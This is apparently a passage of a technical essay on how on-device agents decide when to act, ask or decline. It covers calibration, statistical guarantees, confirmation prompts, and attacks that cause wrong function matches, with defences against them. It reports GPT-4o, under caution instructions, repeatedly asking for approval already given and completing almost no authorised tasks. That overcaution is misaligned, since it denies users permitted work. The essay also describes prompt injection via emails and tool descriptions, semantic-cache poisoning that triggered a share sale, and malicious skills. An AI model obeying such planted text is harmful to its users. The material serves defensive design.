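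A single threshold for the whole library is therefore a mistake. At 0.5, the agent would place orders that are nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and at 0.99 it would keep asking before playing songs. To set *W*, a designer can ask users how many needless questions they would accept to avoid one wrong order. If the answer is 100, *W* is 100 times *Q*.

The idea that a system should sometimes ask or decline is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) added the option of asking the user. It describes a Microsoft program that reads an email and may offer to schedule a meeting.

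Some agents can pass a difficult request to a larger model instead of leaving it to the user. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, give a rule for this case. Suppose the larger model takes *m* steps and is right with probability *a*, the stored function takes one step, and an error costs as much as *L* steps. The stored function is worth using if its own probability of being right, *r*, is high enough:

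$$r > a - \frac{m-1}{L}$$

Suppose the larger model is right 95% of the time and takes six steps. The stored function then has to be right 70% of the time if an error is as bad as 20 extra steps, and 94.5% of the time if it is as bad as 1,000. When errors are that serious, the saved steps hardly matter, and the function has to be about as reliable as the model it replaces. If neither is reliable enough to place an order, the agent should still ask the user.

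### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, and a similarity score isn't one. In the grocery example, the request to cancel had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a function that was certain to be wrong. A classifier's confidence can also mislead, even though it lies between 0 and 1 as a probability does. Scores are calibrated if about 80% of the matches that score 0.8 are right, about 90% of those that score 0.9, and so on.

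To measure calibration, researchers sort test requests into groups with similar scores. In each group *b*, they compare the share of right answers with the average score, and then average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{score}_b \right|$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of requests in the group and *n* is the total. For the SetFit classifier, Basu found a calibration error of 0.515 on the MASSIVE voice commands and 0.423 on the harder NyayaBench requests. On MASSIVE the scores were probably far too low, because SetFit was right on about 92% of requests but rarely gave a score above 0.60. An agent that treated these scores as accurate probabilities would ask about many songs it could safely have played.

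Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The designer chooses the number that works best on labelled examples. This reduced the calibration error to 0.040 on MASSIVE and 0.077 on NyayaBench. For a matcher that uses embeddings, the designer can instead fit a curve that converts each cosine similarity into the share of correct matches at that level.

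Calibration turns the scores into probabilities but doesn't change which function ranks first. The probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for a particular function. SetFit recognised a much larger share of home-control requests than of orders, so a single correction for the whole library could overstate its reliability on orders. The labelled examples also need a realistic share of out-of-library requests, because without them every estimate of *p* will be too high.

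### How much data a guarantee needs

A threshold can look safe in a test by luck, so a designer may want a guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which studies methods that shrink a language model's working memory, shows how requiring a guarantee changes which settings are acceptable. With 1,200 test examples and an error limit of 5%, a setting passes a simple count if it causes at most 60 errors, but passes a test with 95% confidence only if it causes at most 47. One setting caused 48 errors, so it passed only the simple count. On 1,200 new requests it caused 64, slightly more than the limit, although that could be chance.

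Comparing several thresholds makes luck a bigger problem, because one of them may do well by accident. A common remedy adds a safety margin to each measured error rate, based on a result called Hoeffding's inequality:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of labelled examples, *K* is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With 1,000 examples, 20 thresholds and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. The guaranteed limit on the error rate therefore can't be lower than about 5.5%, even for a threshold that made no errors in the test.

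Hoeffding's margin is large because it doesn't depend on how rare the errors were. An exact calculation gives a tighter limit. If the true error rate is *e*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* examples is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For the same 1,000 examples and 20 thresholds, a perfect result then guarantees an error rate of at most about 0.6%. If the designer fixes one threshold before the test, the limit falls to 0.3%, and about 3,000 examples without an error would lower it to 0.1%.

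Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine ways to calculate such guarantees for personal agents. One of the most useful improvements is to test the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, the margin no longer has to grow with the number of thresholds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains the general method, Learn Then Test. With a limit of 10% and 90% confidence, testing in this order raised coverage on MASSIVE from 73.8% to 94.0%.

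NyayaBench had only 134 examples for choosing the threshold. With 100 candidate thresholds, the Hoeffding margin alone was 16.1 points, so none could meet the 10% limit. Testing the thresholds in order allowed the agent to handle 3.4% of requests. Basu then used the error rates from MASSIVE as a starting estimate, which raised that share to 18.5%.

These guarantees are weaker than they seem because they count errors as a share of all requests, including those the agent declines. Without any threshold, SetFit was wrong on 7.6% of the MASSIVE requests, so it met the 10% limit without declining any. On NyayaBench, an agent that handled 18.5% of requests and got half of those wrong would still be within the limit. Applying the cost rule requires the share of wrong matches among those the agent acts on, measured separately for each function where a mistake would be serious.

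A private library rarely has enough data for that. The agent in the example needs a *p* above 0.99 before it places orders without asking, and establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 orders without an error. Someone who shops once a week would need almost six years. A single error would raise the number of orders to about 470.

### Functions that change

Such guarantees also assume that future requests resemble the labelled ones. But a stored function can stop working because a shop redesigns its service or a friend gets a new phone number, and the user's requests can change too.

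Zhou and colleagues studied this problem with stored shortcuts for answering questions about a database whose facts changed during the test. Their method gives each new shortcut one unit of imaginary money and bets it on the shortcut being more useful than working out the answer afresh. Each checked use raises or lowers the total. The agent trusts the shortcut once the total reaches 20, because a useless shortcut has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting that far.

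One shortcut reached 20 after 33 checks. It needed so few checks because it only had to be right more than 49% of the time to be worth using. A change in the facts then lowered its reliability from 100% to 37%, and a monitor withdrew it at the fourth check. Two common methods that count successes and failures equally had not withdrawn it by the end of the test. They gave 2,427 outdated answers, compared with 29 under the monitor.

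Counting successes and failures equally doesn't work because a damaged function may still succeed most of the time. If its reliability falls from 95% to 75%, it still succeeds three times for every failure, so its score keeps rising. Zhou and colleagues calculate that in this case a failure should count about seven times as much as a success.

Functions that people seldom use may change before they have earned any trust. Suppose that changes come at random, ν times a year on average, and that a function needs *T* years of checked use after each one. In the study's model, the agent can trust it for this share of the time:

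$$e^{-\nu T}$$

With one change a year, a lamp function that someone uses ten times a day and that needs 33 checks would be trusted about 99% of the time. A weekly grocery order that needs 300 checks would be trusted 0.3% of the time, so the agent would have to keep asking about orders indefinitely.

### How vCache learns its thresholds

vCache, the semantic cache by Schroeder and colleagues, combines calibration, separate thresholds and a guarantee. Each stored entry has a record of earlier matches, with their similarity scores and whether they were right. From this record, vCache fits a curve for the probability that a match with similarity *s* is right:

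$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (s - t)}}$$

The value *t* is the similarity at which half the matches are right, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. With few observations the curve is uncertain, so vCache reuses the stored answer only some of the time, at random. Otherwise it compares the stored answer with a new one, which adds an observation. vCache won't reuse an entry until the entry has six observations, two of which are built in.

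*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* re-ran this method in 2026 with error targets from 1% to 7%:

| Requests | Reused at the 1% target | Reused at the 7% target | Wrong at the 7% target, of all requests | Wrong at the 7% target, of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 1.21% | 3.57% | 0.20% | 6% |
| Search queries | 0.80% | 3.06% | 0.68% | 22% |
| Quora questions | 0.12% | 0.91% | 0.74% | 81% |

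vCache stayed well below its error target on every dataset, but it reused very little. This doesn't contradict the increase of up to 12.5 times that Schroeder and colleagues report, since a large ratio can still mean a low rate.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows again why it matters what an error rate is divided by. On Quora, vCache met a 7% error target even though most of the answers it reused were wrong according to the labels. Many of those labels are mistaken, so the true share of wrong answers is probably much lower, but vCache would still meet the target if 81% of the reused answers were wrong.

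vCache reused so little partly because it stored every request as a new entry. Paraphrases of one question therefore spread their matches over many entries, and few entries collected four real observations. In a function library, all the ways of asking for groceries lead to the same entry, so its record would grow faster.

The agent can also collect observations without a language model by asking the user. The user's answer can prevent an error, and it labels the match as right or wrong. An agent could therefore ask the user to confirm each run of a new function, then ask less often as the record grows, provided that the answers are reliable.

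### Asking for confirmation

Google recommends confirmation for the highest-stakes actions. Its Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells developers to require explicit approval in a dialog before a language model deletes data, makes an in-app purchase, sends a message or changes critical settings. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives similar advice.

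OWASP suggests that the function itself can contain the approval step, so that a function for posting on social media always asks the user before it posts. This works well against wrong matches because the question appears no matter why the agent chose the function. In Apple's App Intents framework, developers can add this step by calling `requestConfirmation` inside an action, which stops if the user refuses. The approval step protects only the actions whose developers included it.

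Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that a request for approval should name the specific action and its key details, so that the user isn't just clicking through a vague warning. For an order or a message, this means at least the action, the recipient and any amount. If the user wanted to cancel a grocery order but the agent is about to place a new one, the user will probably say yes to "Are you sure?" The mistake is obvious if the agent instead asks, "Place a new order for 6 yogurts, £5, to 12 Hill Street?"

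The agent should build its confirmation question from the function and parameters it is about to run, not from the user's request. Otherwise it might ask "Cancel your grocery order?", get a yes and then place a new order.

People often approve prompts without reading them. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. But design makes a difference. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Neither study involved assistants, whose spoken questions can also go unheard. This apparently happened when Alexa sent a family's conversation to a contact.

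The cost rule can include this problem. If users approve a share *h* of wrong actions, asking has an expected cost of *Q* + (1 − *p*)(*D* + *hW*). It is then better than declining only if:

$$p > \frac{Q + hW}{D + hW}$$

For the grocery order, the threshold for asking is 0.2 if users never approve a wrong action, 0.6 if they approve one in twenty, and 0.84 if they approve one in five. Declining can therefore be safer than asking when a match is doubtful and the action is costly. The formula also supports leaving out prompts for lamps and songs, since people who are often asked trivial questions probably learn to say yes.

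### Drafts, delays and undo

An agent can prepare an action and leave the final step to the user. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant writes emails, but the user has to review each one and press "send". This takes longer than answering a yes-or-no question, but the user sees the whole message, including wording that an automated verifier may be unable to check. Similarly, an agent could fill a shopping cart and leave the payment to the user.

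With a delay, the agent announces the action and carries it out unless the user objects. Gmail does this with emails when it holds them for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". Suppose the delay costs *d* and the user catches a share *u* of the wrong actions in time. A delayed action is better than asking if:

$$d + (1 - p)(1 - u)W < Q$$

If the delay carries a penalty of 0.2 and users catch half the wrong orders, the threshold for acting on the grocery order falls only from 0.99 to 0.984. If they catch nine in ten, it falls to 0.92. A delay therefore helps little unless the user notices the announcement, which should name the action, recipient and amount, as a prompt would.

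Undo works differently because the agent has to reverse an action that has already happened. If a shop accepts free cancellations for an hour and the user is likely to notice a wrong order by then, its harm, *W*, might fall from 100 to 10, which lowers the threshold for acting to 0.9. For a message that someone has already read, *W* doesn't change.

OWASP also recommends logs and rate limits, which can contain the damage from wrong actions but don't prevent them. For example, a limit of one grocery order a day would allow the first wrong order but stop the agent from placing more that day if the user kept repeating the request.

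### The case for abstaining, and its price

Developers have little incentive to build agents that ask or decline. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a "compliance bias" in how developers test agents. Most tests reward finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail usually scores at least as well as one that asks. The researchers cite work on web-agent graders that score an agent zero whether it declines or leaks a user's credit card details.

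Their alternative is informed abstention, in which the agent holds back the next call, names what is missing and offers a way to continue. They distinguish three situations, which the grocery order can illustrate:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail | The user hasn't said which yogurts | Ask for that detail and nothing else |
| Confirmation of a fact | The agent can't tell whether the last order went through | Check once, then hand over to the user |
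| Approval | The next call will spend money | Describe the purchase and ask |

The conditions depend on the function's requirements, not the model's confidence, so they still apply when the agent is confident but wrong. They suit a fixed library because a designer can label each function once with its required parameters, the facts to check and whether it needs approval. Checking facts would also help when an agent wrongly reports that an order failed, because the agent would look for the order before placing another.

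Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea in 144 simulated scenarios from staff administration and computer operations. In 120 of them something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. Seven language models went through them without any policy, with written instructions to be careful, and with checks in the surrounding program that ran before each call. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

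| Safeguard | Blocked when something was missing | Completed when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 57% |
| Written instructions | 76% | 44% |
| Checks before each call | 90% | 83% |

With written instructions, some models completed almost none of the authorised tasks. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24, compared with 19 without the instructions, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. With the checks, it completed 22. In some of the remaining 10% of cases in the middle column, the model refused on its own, which the measure doesn't count as a block.

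The evidence is preliminary. The 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals. There are only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points. The check for approval also relied on GPT-4o, which a phone can't use without an internet connection.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of roughly the size that could run on a phone, the checks raised the number of blocked hazards from 61 to 105 out of 120 but lowered the number of completed tasks from 22 to 18 out of 24. Real requests would be hazardous less often than those in the test. If something were missing in one request in twenty, then in every 1,000 requests the checks would stop about 18 more hazardous actions and 158 more legitimate ones. That is about nine needless stops for each hazard stopped, which is acceptable for preventing a wrong order but not a wrong song.

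## Can an attacker cause a wrong match?

An attacker can cause wrong matches deliberately, whereas the cost rule treats them as accidents that happen at some measurable rate. If closeness in embedding space decides which function runs, anyone who can add an entry to the library, or shape the words that the agent takes as a request, can influence the choice. A high score doesn't protect against this, because the attacker is trying to produce one.

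### Skill squatting on voice assistants

This problem first appeared on smart speakers, where it relied on sound instead of embeddings. Amazon lets outside developers publish voice apps, called skills, which users open by saying their names. Since April 2017, Alexa has been able to open a skill that the user never enabled. A developer could therefore publish a skill under a name that Alexa tends to transcribe by mistake when people ask for a different skill. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) named this "skill squatting", after the practice of registering web addresses that resemble popular ones.

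Kumar and colleagues tested Alexa on recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers. Alexa misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, usually as the same wrong word. The researchers used such errors to build 27 pairs of skills in a private test environment. In 25 pairs, the squatting skill opened at least once when the speaker had asked for the other skill. Success rates in those pairs ranged from 3% to 100%. Some names worked mainly on speakers from one region or of one gender.

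The public store already held 381 pairs of skills with confusable names, but Kumar and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to deceive. Some users evidently got the wrong skill anyway. A reviewer of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, complained of hearing facts about fish.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous Skills*, submitted look-alike skills to the public stores. Amazon approved five and Google approved one. Four of the Amazon skills imitated the name of a popular skill for sleep sounds, offered similar sounds and collected no private information. In one month, 2,699 people opened them. This figure doesn't count wrong matches, because some people may have wanted the new skills, but some of the commands people gave made sense only for the popular skill. In a survey of 156 smart-speaker owners, 28% said they had opened a skill they didn't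 intend to.

Both companies acknowledged the problem. Amazon said it reviews skills before publication and has ways to detect and remove deceptive ones (ITPro, *Researchers uncover new exploits in voice-powered assistants*). Google already banned some words from names, such as "launch", and planned to ban "please" too (PYMNTS, *The Voice Ecosystems' Emerging Security Threats*). The assistants chose the longest name that matched a request, so an attacker could add "please" to a name to capture requests from polite users. The researchers doubted that these measures were enough, and *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* later described getting past Amazon's review "effortlessly".

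Even so, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues found no systematic malicious use of name squatting when they examined 90,194 Alexa skills for their 2021 conference paper, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* They found 85 pairs of names that might be squatting, and some developers had squatted on their own skills to catch variant spellings. They caution that Amazon's countermeasures may explain the result. They also found that developers could change the code behind a skill after approval without a new review, a gap that applies to any shared library.

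Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *SkillFence*, report that their user-side defence secured about 91% of the skills a user would need, but had a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

### Collisions in shared caches

Skill squatting depends on predictable mishearing. For embeddings, the equivalent is a collision, in which two texts with different meanings get embeddings close enough to match. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) studies deliberate collisions in a semantic cache shared by many customers of one service. The attacker can send ordinary requests and see the replies and how long they take, but can't read or edit the cache and doesn't know the embedding model or the threshold. The service answers the attacker's request and stores the answer. When another customer later sends a harmless request that collides with the attacker's, the cache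 returns the stored answer.

The researchers compare embeddings with hashes, the short codes that security software computes from a text. In a good hash, changing one letter changes the whole code unpredictably, which makes it hard to find a second text with the same code. An embedding has to do the opposite, because a cache is useful only if similar requests get similar embeddings. They also derive a lower limit on wrong matches for a stored answer:

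$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match}) \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{stored answer is right})}{P(\text{match})}$$

If a stored answer is right for 4% of requests but 6% of requests match it, at least a third of the matches are wrong. This explains why loose matching causes errors even without an attacker, but the evidence on how easily an attacker can exploit those errors comes from the experiments.

The two versions of the attack made 87% and 83% of harmless requests retrieve the planted entry in GPTCache, an open-source cache. The rates were 81% and 78% on Amazon Bedrock, and 88% and 87% on Microsoft Azure. Keeping the embedding model secret helped only partly, because collisions prepared on one model worked on a different one 50% to 87% of the time.

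The attacked system most similar to a function library was a cache that stored tool calls. Under attack, the agent chose the right tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%. (The paper's formula defines the 8.7% as the rate of choosing the attacker's tool, but that would contradict the reported hit rate of 90.6%.) In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news. The cache returned a planted entry, and the agent placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

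Giving each user a separate cache stops users from attacking each other this way, but the service then reuses fewer answers, so it pays for more computation and responds more slowly. The researchers also tried adding a secret string to every request before embedding it, which lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

### A defence for shared caches

In September 2026, an overlapping team published a defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. Here Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who has full access to the embedding model but still can't edit the cache or see the victim's exact request in advance. They noticed that poisoned entries combine a paraphrase of the target question with extra material that changes the answer. The defence looks for that extra material by deleting parts of the stored request and measuring whether the remainder is closer to the new one:

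$$\text{Deletion Gain} = \max_{s} \cos(E(s), E(q)) - \cos(E(k), E(q))$$

Here *q* is the new request, *k* is the stored request, *s* is any shortened version of *k*, and *E* is the embedding function. If the full stored request scores 0.92 and a shortened version scores 0.97, the gain is 0.05. Shortening an honest paraphrase usually lowers its score, so its gain is near or below zero.

Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a gain, so a second check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects a match only if both checks flag it. The defence wrongly rejected 48–94% of matches with harmless additions before the second check was added, and 6–13% afterwards.

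The test used about 2,400 poisoned entries of three types. The researchers set each defence to reject about 5% of legitimate matches, and measured how often the attack succeeded from start to finish:

| Poisoned entries | No defence | New defence | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fluent requests | 30.0% | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| Requests built from templates | 80.2% | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Collisions, as in the January study | 91.6% | 1.4% | 0% |

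The language model took 4.4 seconds per match, and the new defence took about 0.02 milliseconds. The defence also stores 11 to 104 kilobytes of extra data per entry, so a library of 100 functions would need at most about 10 megabytes.

In the same test, raising the similarity threshold until the cache lost 5% of its legitimate matches blocked 95.5% of the January attack's collisions, although an attacker who expected a stricter threshold might do better. The higher threshold blocked only 24% of the fluent requests. Attackers who adapted to the new defence did better, but the success rate of the most successful of five such attacks still fell from 58.7% to 8.7%.

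### Private libraries

An attacker has little opportunity to cause a wrong match in a library that only its user can add to. Unlike a shared cache, the library is isolated from other users, and this isolation has almost no downside because the phone has one main user anyway. However, if the agent passes difficult requests to a cloud service with a shared cache, it is exposed to that cache's risks.

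An attacker can also work through the request. A smart speaker can pick up speech from a television, and an agent that reads emails or web pages may mistake a sentence in one for an instruction from its user. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026), a survey, points out that such hostile text can make an agent misuse a legitimate function, so vetting the functions doesn't prevent this. The fixed library still limits the damage, but the risk is much greater if it can send money than if it controls only lamps and playlists.

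Agents that save their own successful runs are somewhat more exposed. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes how harmful guidance can enter a library through the experiences an agent turns into new skills, without anyone editing the library. A user who approves each new function might notice the harmful guidance, provided the agent shows what the function does.

### Shared functions and app actions

Tzachristas proposes that users share their functions with a community, and systems such as Android's AppFunctions let apps supply their own functions. In both cases, a stranger writes the description that the matcher uses.

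Even an app developer who isn't malicious has a reason to influence the match, because they benefit when an agent picks their function over a competitor's. *ToolTweak* (2025) found that changing only the name and description raised the selection rate of almost any tool. An agent based on a DeepSeek model selected each reworded tool around 60% of the time on average.

An attacker can cause wrong matches by manipulating tool descriptions. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), manipulated descriptions always appeared among the search results on one benchmark, and GPT-4o then chose the attacker's tool 96% of the time, even though the attackers had prepared the descriptions on a different model. Two defences meant to make models ignore injected instructions failed, and three detectors missed most or all of the malicious descriptions. An agent that runs the closest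 function has even less protection, because no language model checks the choice after the search.

An attacker can also crowd the right function out of the search results. *ToolFlood* (2026) demonstrates this attack, and its effect doesn't depend on which language model makes the final choice. The paper also mentions a partial remedy for the older attacks, which is to rank a tool lower if its description is unusually generic or reads like an instruction to the model.

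### Malicious skills in public registries

Anyone may contribute agent skills to public registries, and these skills often include scripts as well as instructions. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), registries commonly rank skills by embedding similarity, so a skill's text affects who finds it.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, or about 0.16%. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted more than 800 in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its contents. The first figure covers a large population and counts only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers confirmed, while the second describes one registry during an attack. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills, but that includes code that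 is careless rather than malicious. It also excludes skills whose source had already disappeared, which may have been worse than average.

These figures show how many bad entries are on offer, not how often an agent picks one by mistake. A skill with its own scripts can also do more damage than a stored function limited to approved API calls.

An attacker could also squat on a skill name that language models often invent, by registering it and waiting for a model to recommend it. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), language models that recommended skills invented names 6.5% to 62% of the time, depending on the configuration. Letting the models search real skills first cut the rate by 37.6 percentage points. A matcher with a fixed library can't invent an entry, so this attack matters only when the agent helps the user look for new functions.

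### Reducing the exposure

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically. ClawHub, for example, combines a search for known malware with a language model that analyses the code, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). Scanning has limits. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers who republish the same malicious skill under new names, and *Context Matters* (2026) warns that a high share of flagged skills may be false alarms. A scanner that looks for malicious code would also pass a harmless ordering function whose description covers far too many requests. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) similarly notes that a skill with benign contents can still be risky if it has too much authority.

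The cache defence would need changes to protect a function library. Its further check relies on an answer that a model generated from the stored request, but a function's API calls don't come from its description in that way. Deletion Gain alone would probably raise too many false alarms. For example, deleting the second half of the honest description "order groceries and track the delivery" brings it closer to the request "order groceries".

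A more direct approach is for the platform to write the description instead of the contributor, as Apple does with its app schemas. App Shortcuts, by contrast, let developers write the phrases. The app name in each phrase prevents many accidental matches, but an attacker can imitate a name, as skill squatters did. Kumar and colleagues suggested that Amazon compare the spelling and pronunciation of each new name with existing ones, and a phone could do the same whenever the user adds a shared function.

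An agent could also write its own description of a shared function, based on the API calls the function contains, and compare requests with that description. When a shared function and one of the user's own have similar scores, the agent could choose the user's. Each new version of a shared function should need new approval, which would close the gap that Lentzsch and colleagues found. Before a shared function spends money or sends anything, the confirmation prompt should name the function's author as well as the action, because a user who asked for Capital One has no other way to notice that "Capital Won" is about to run.
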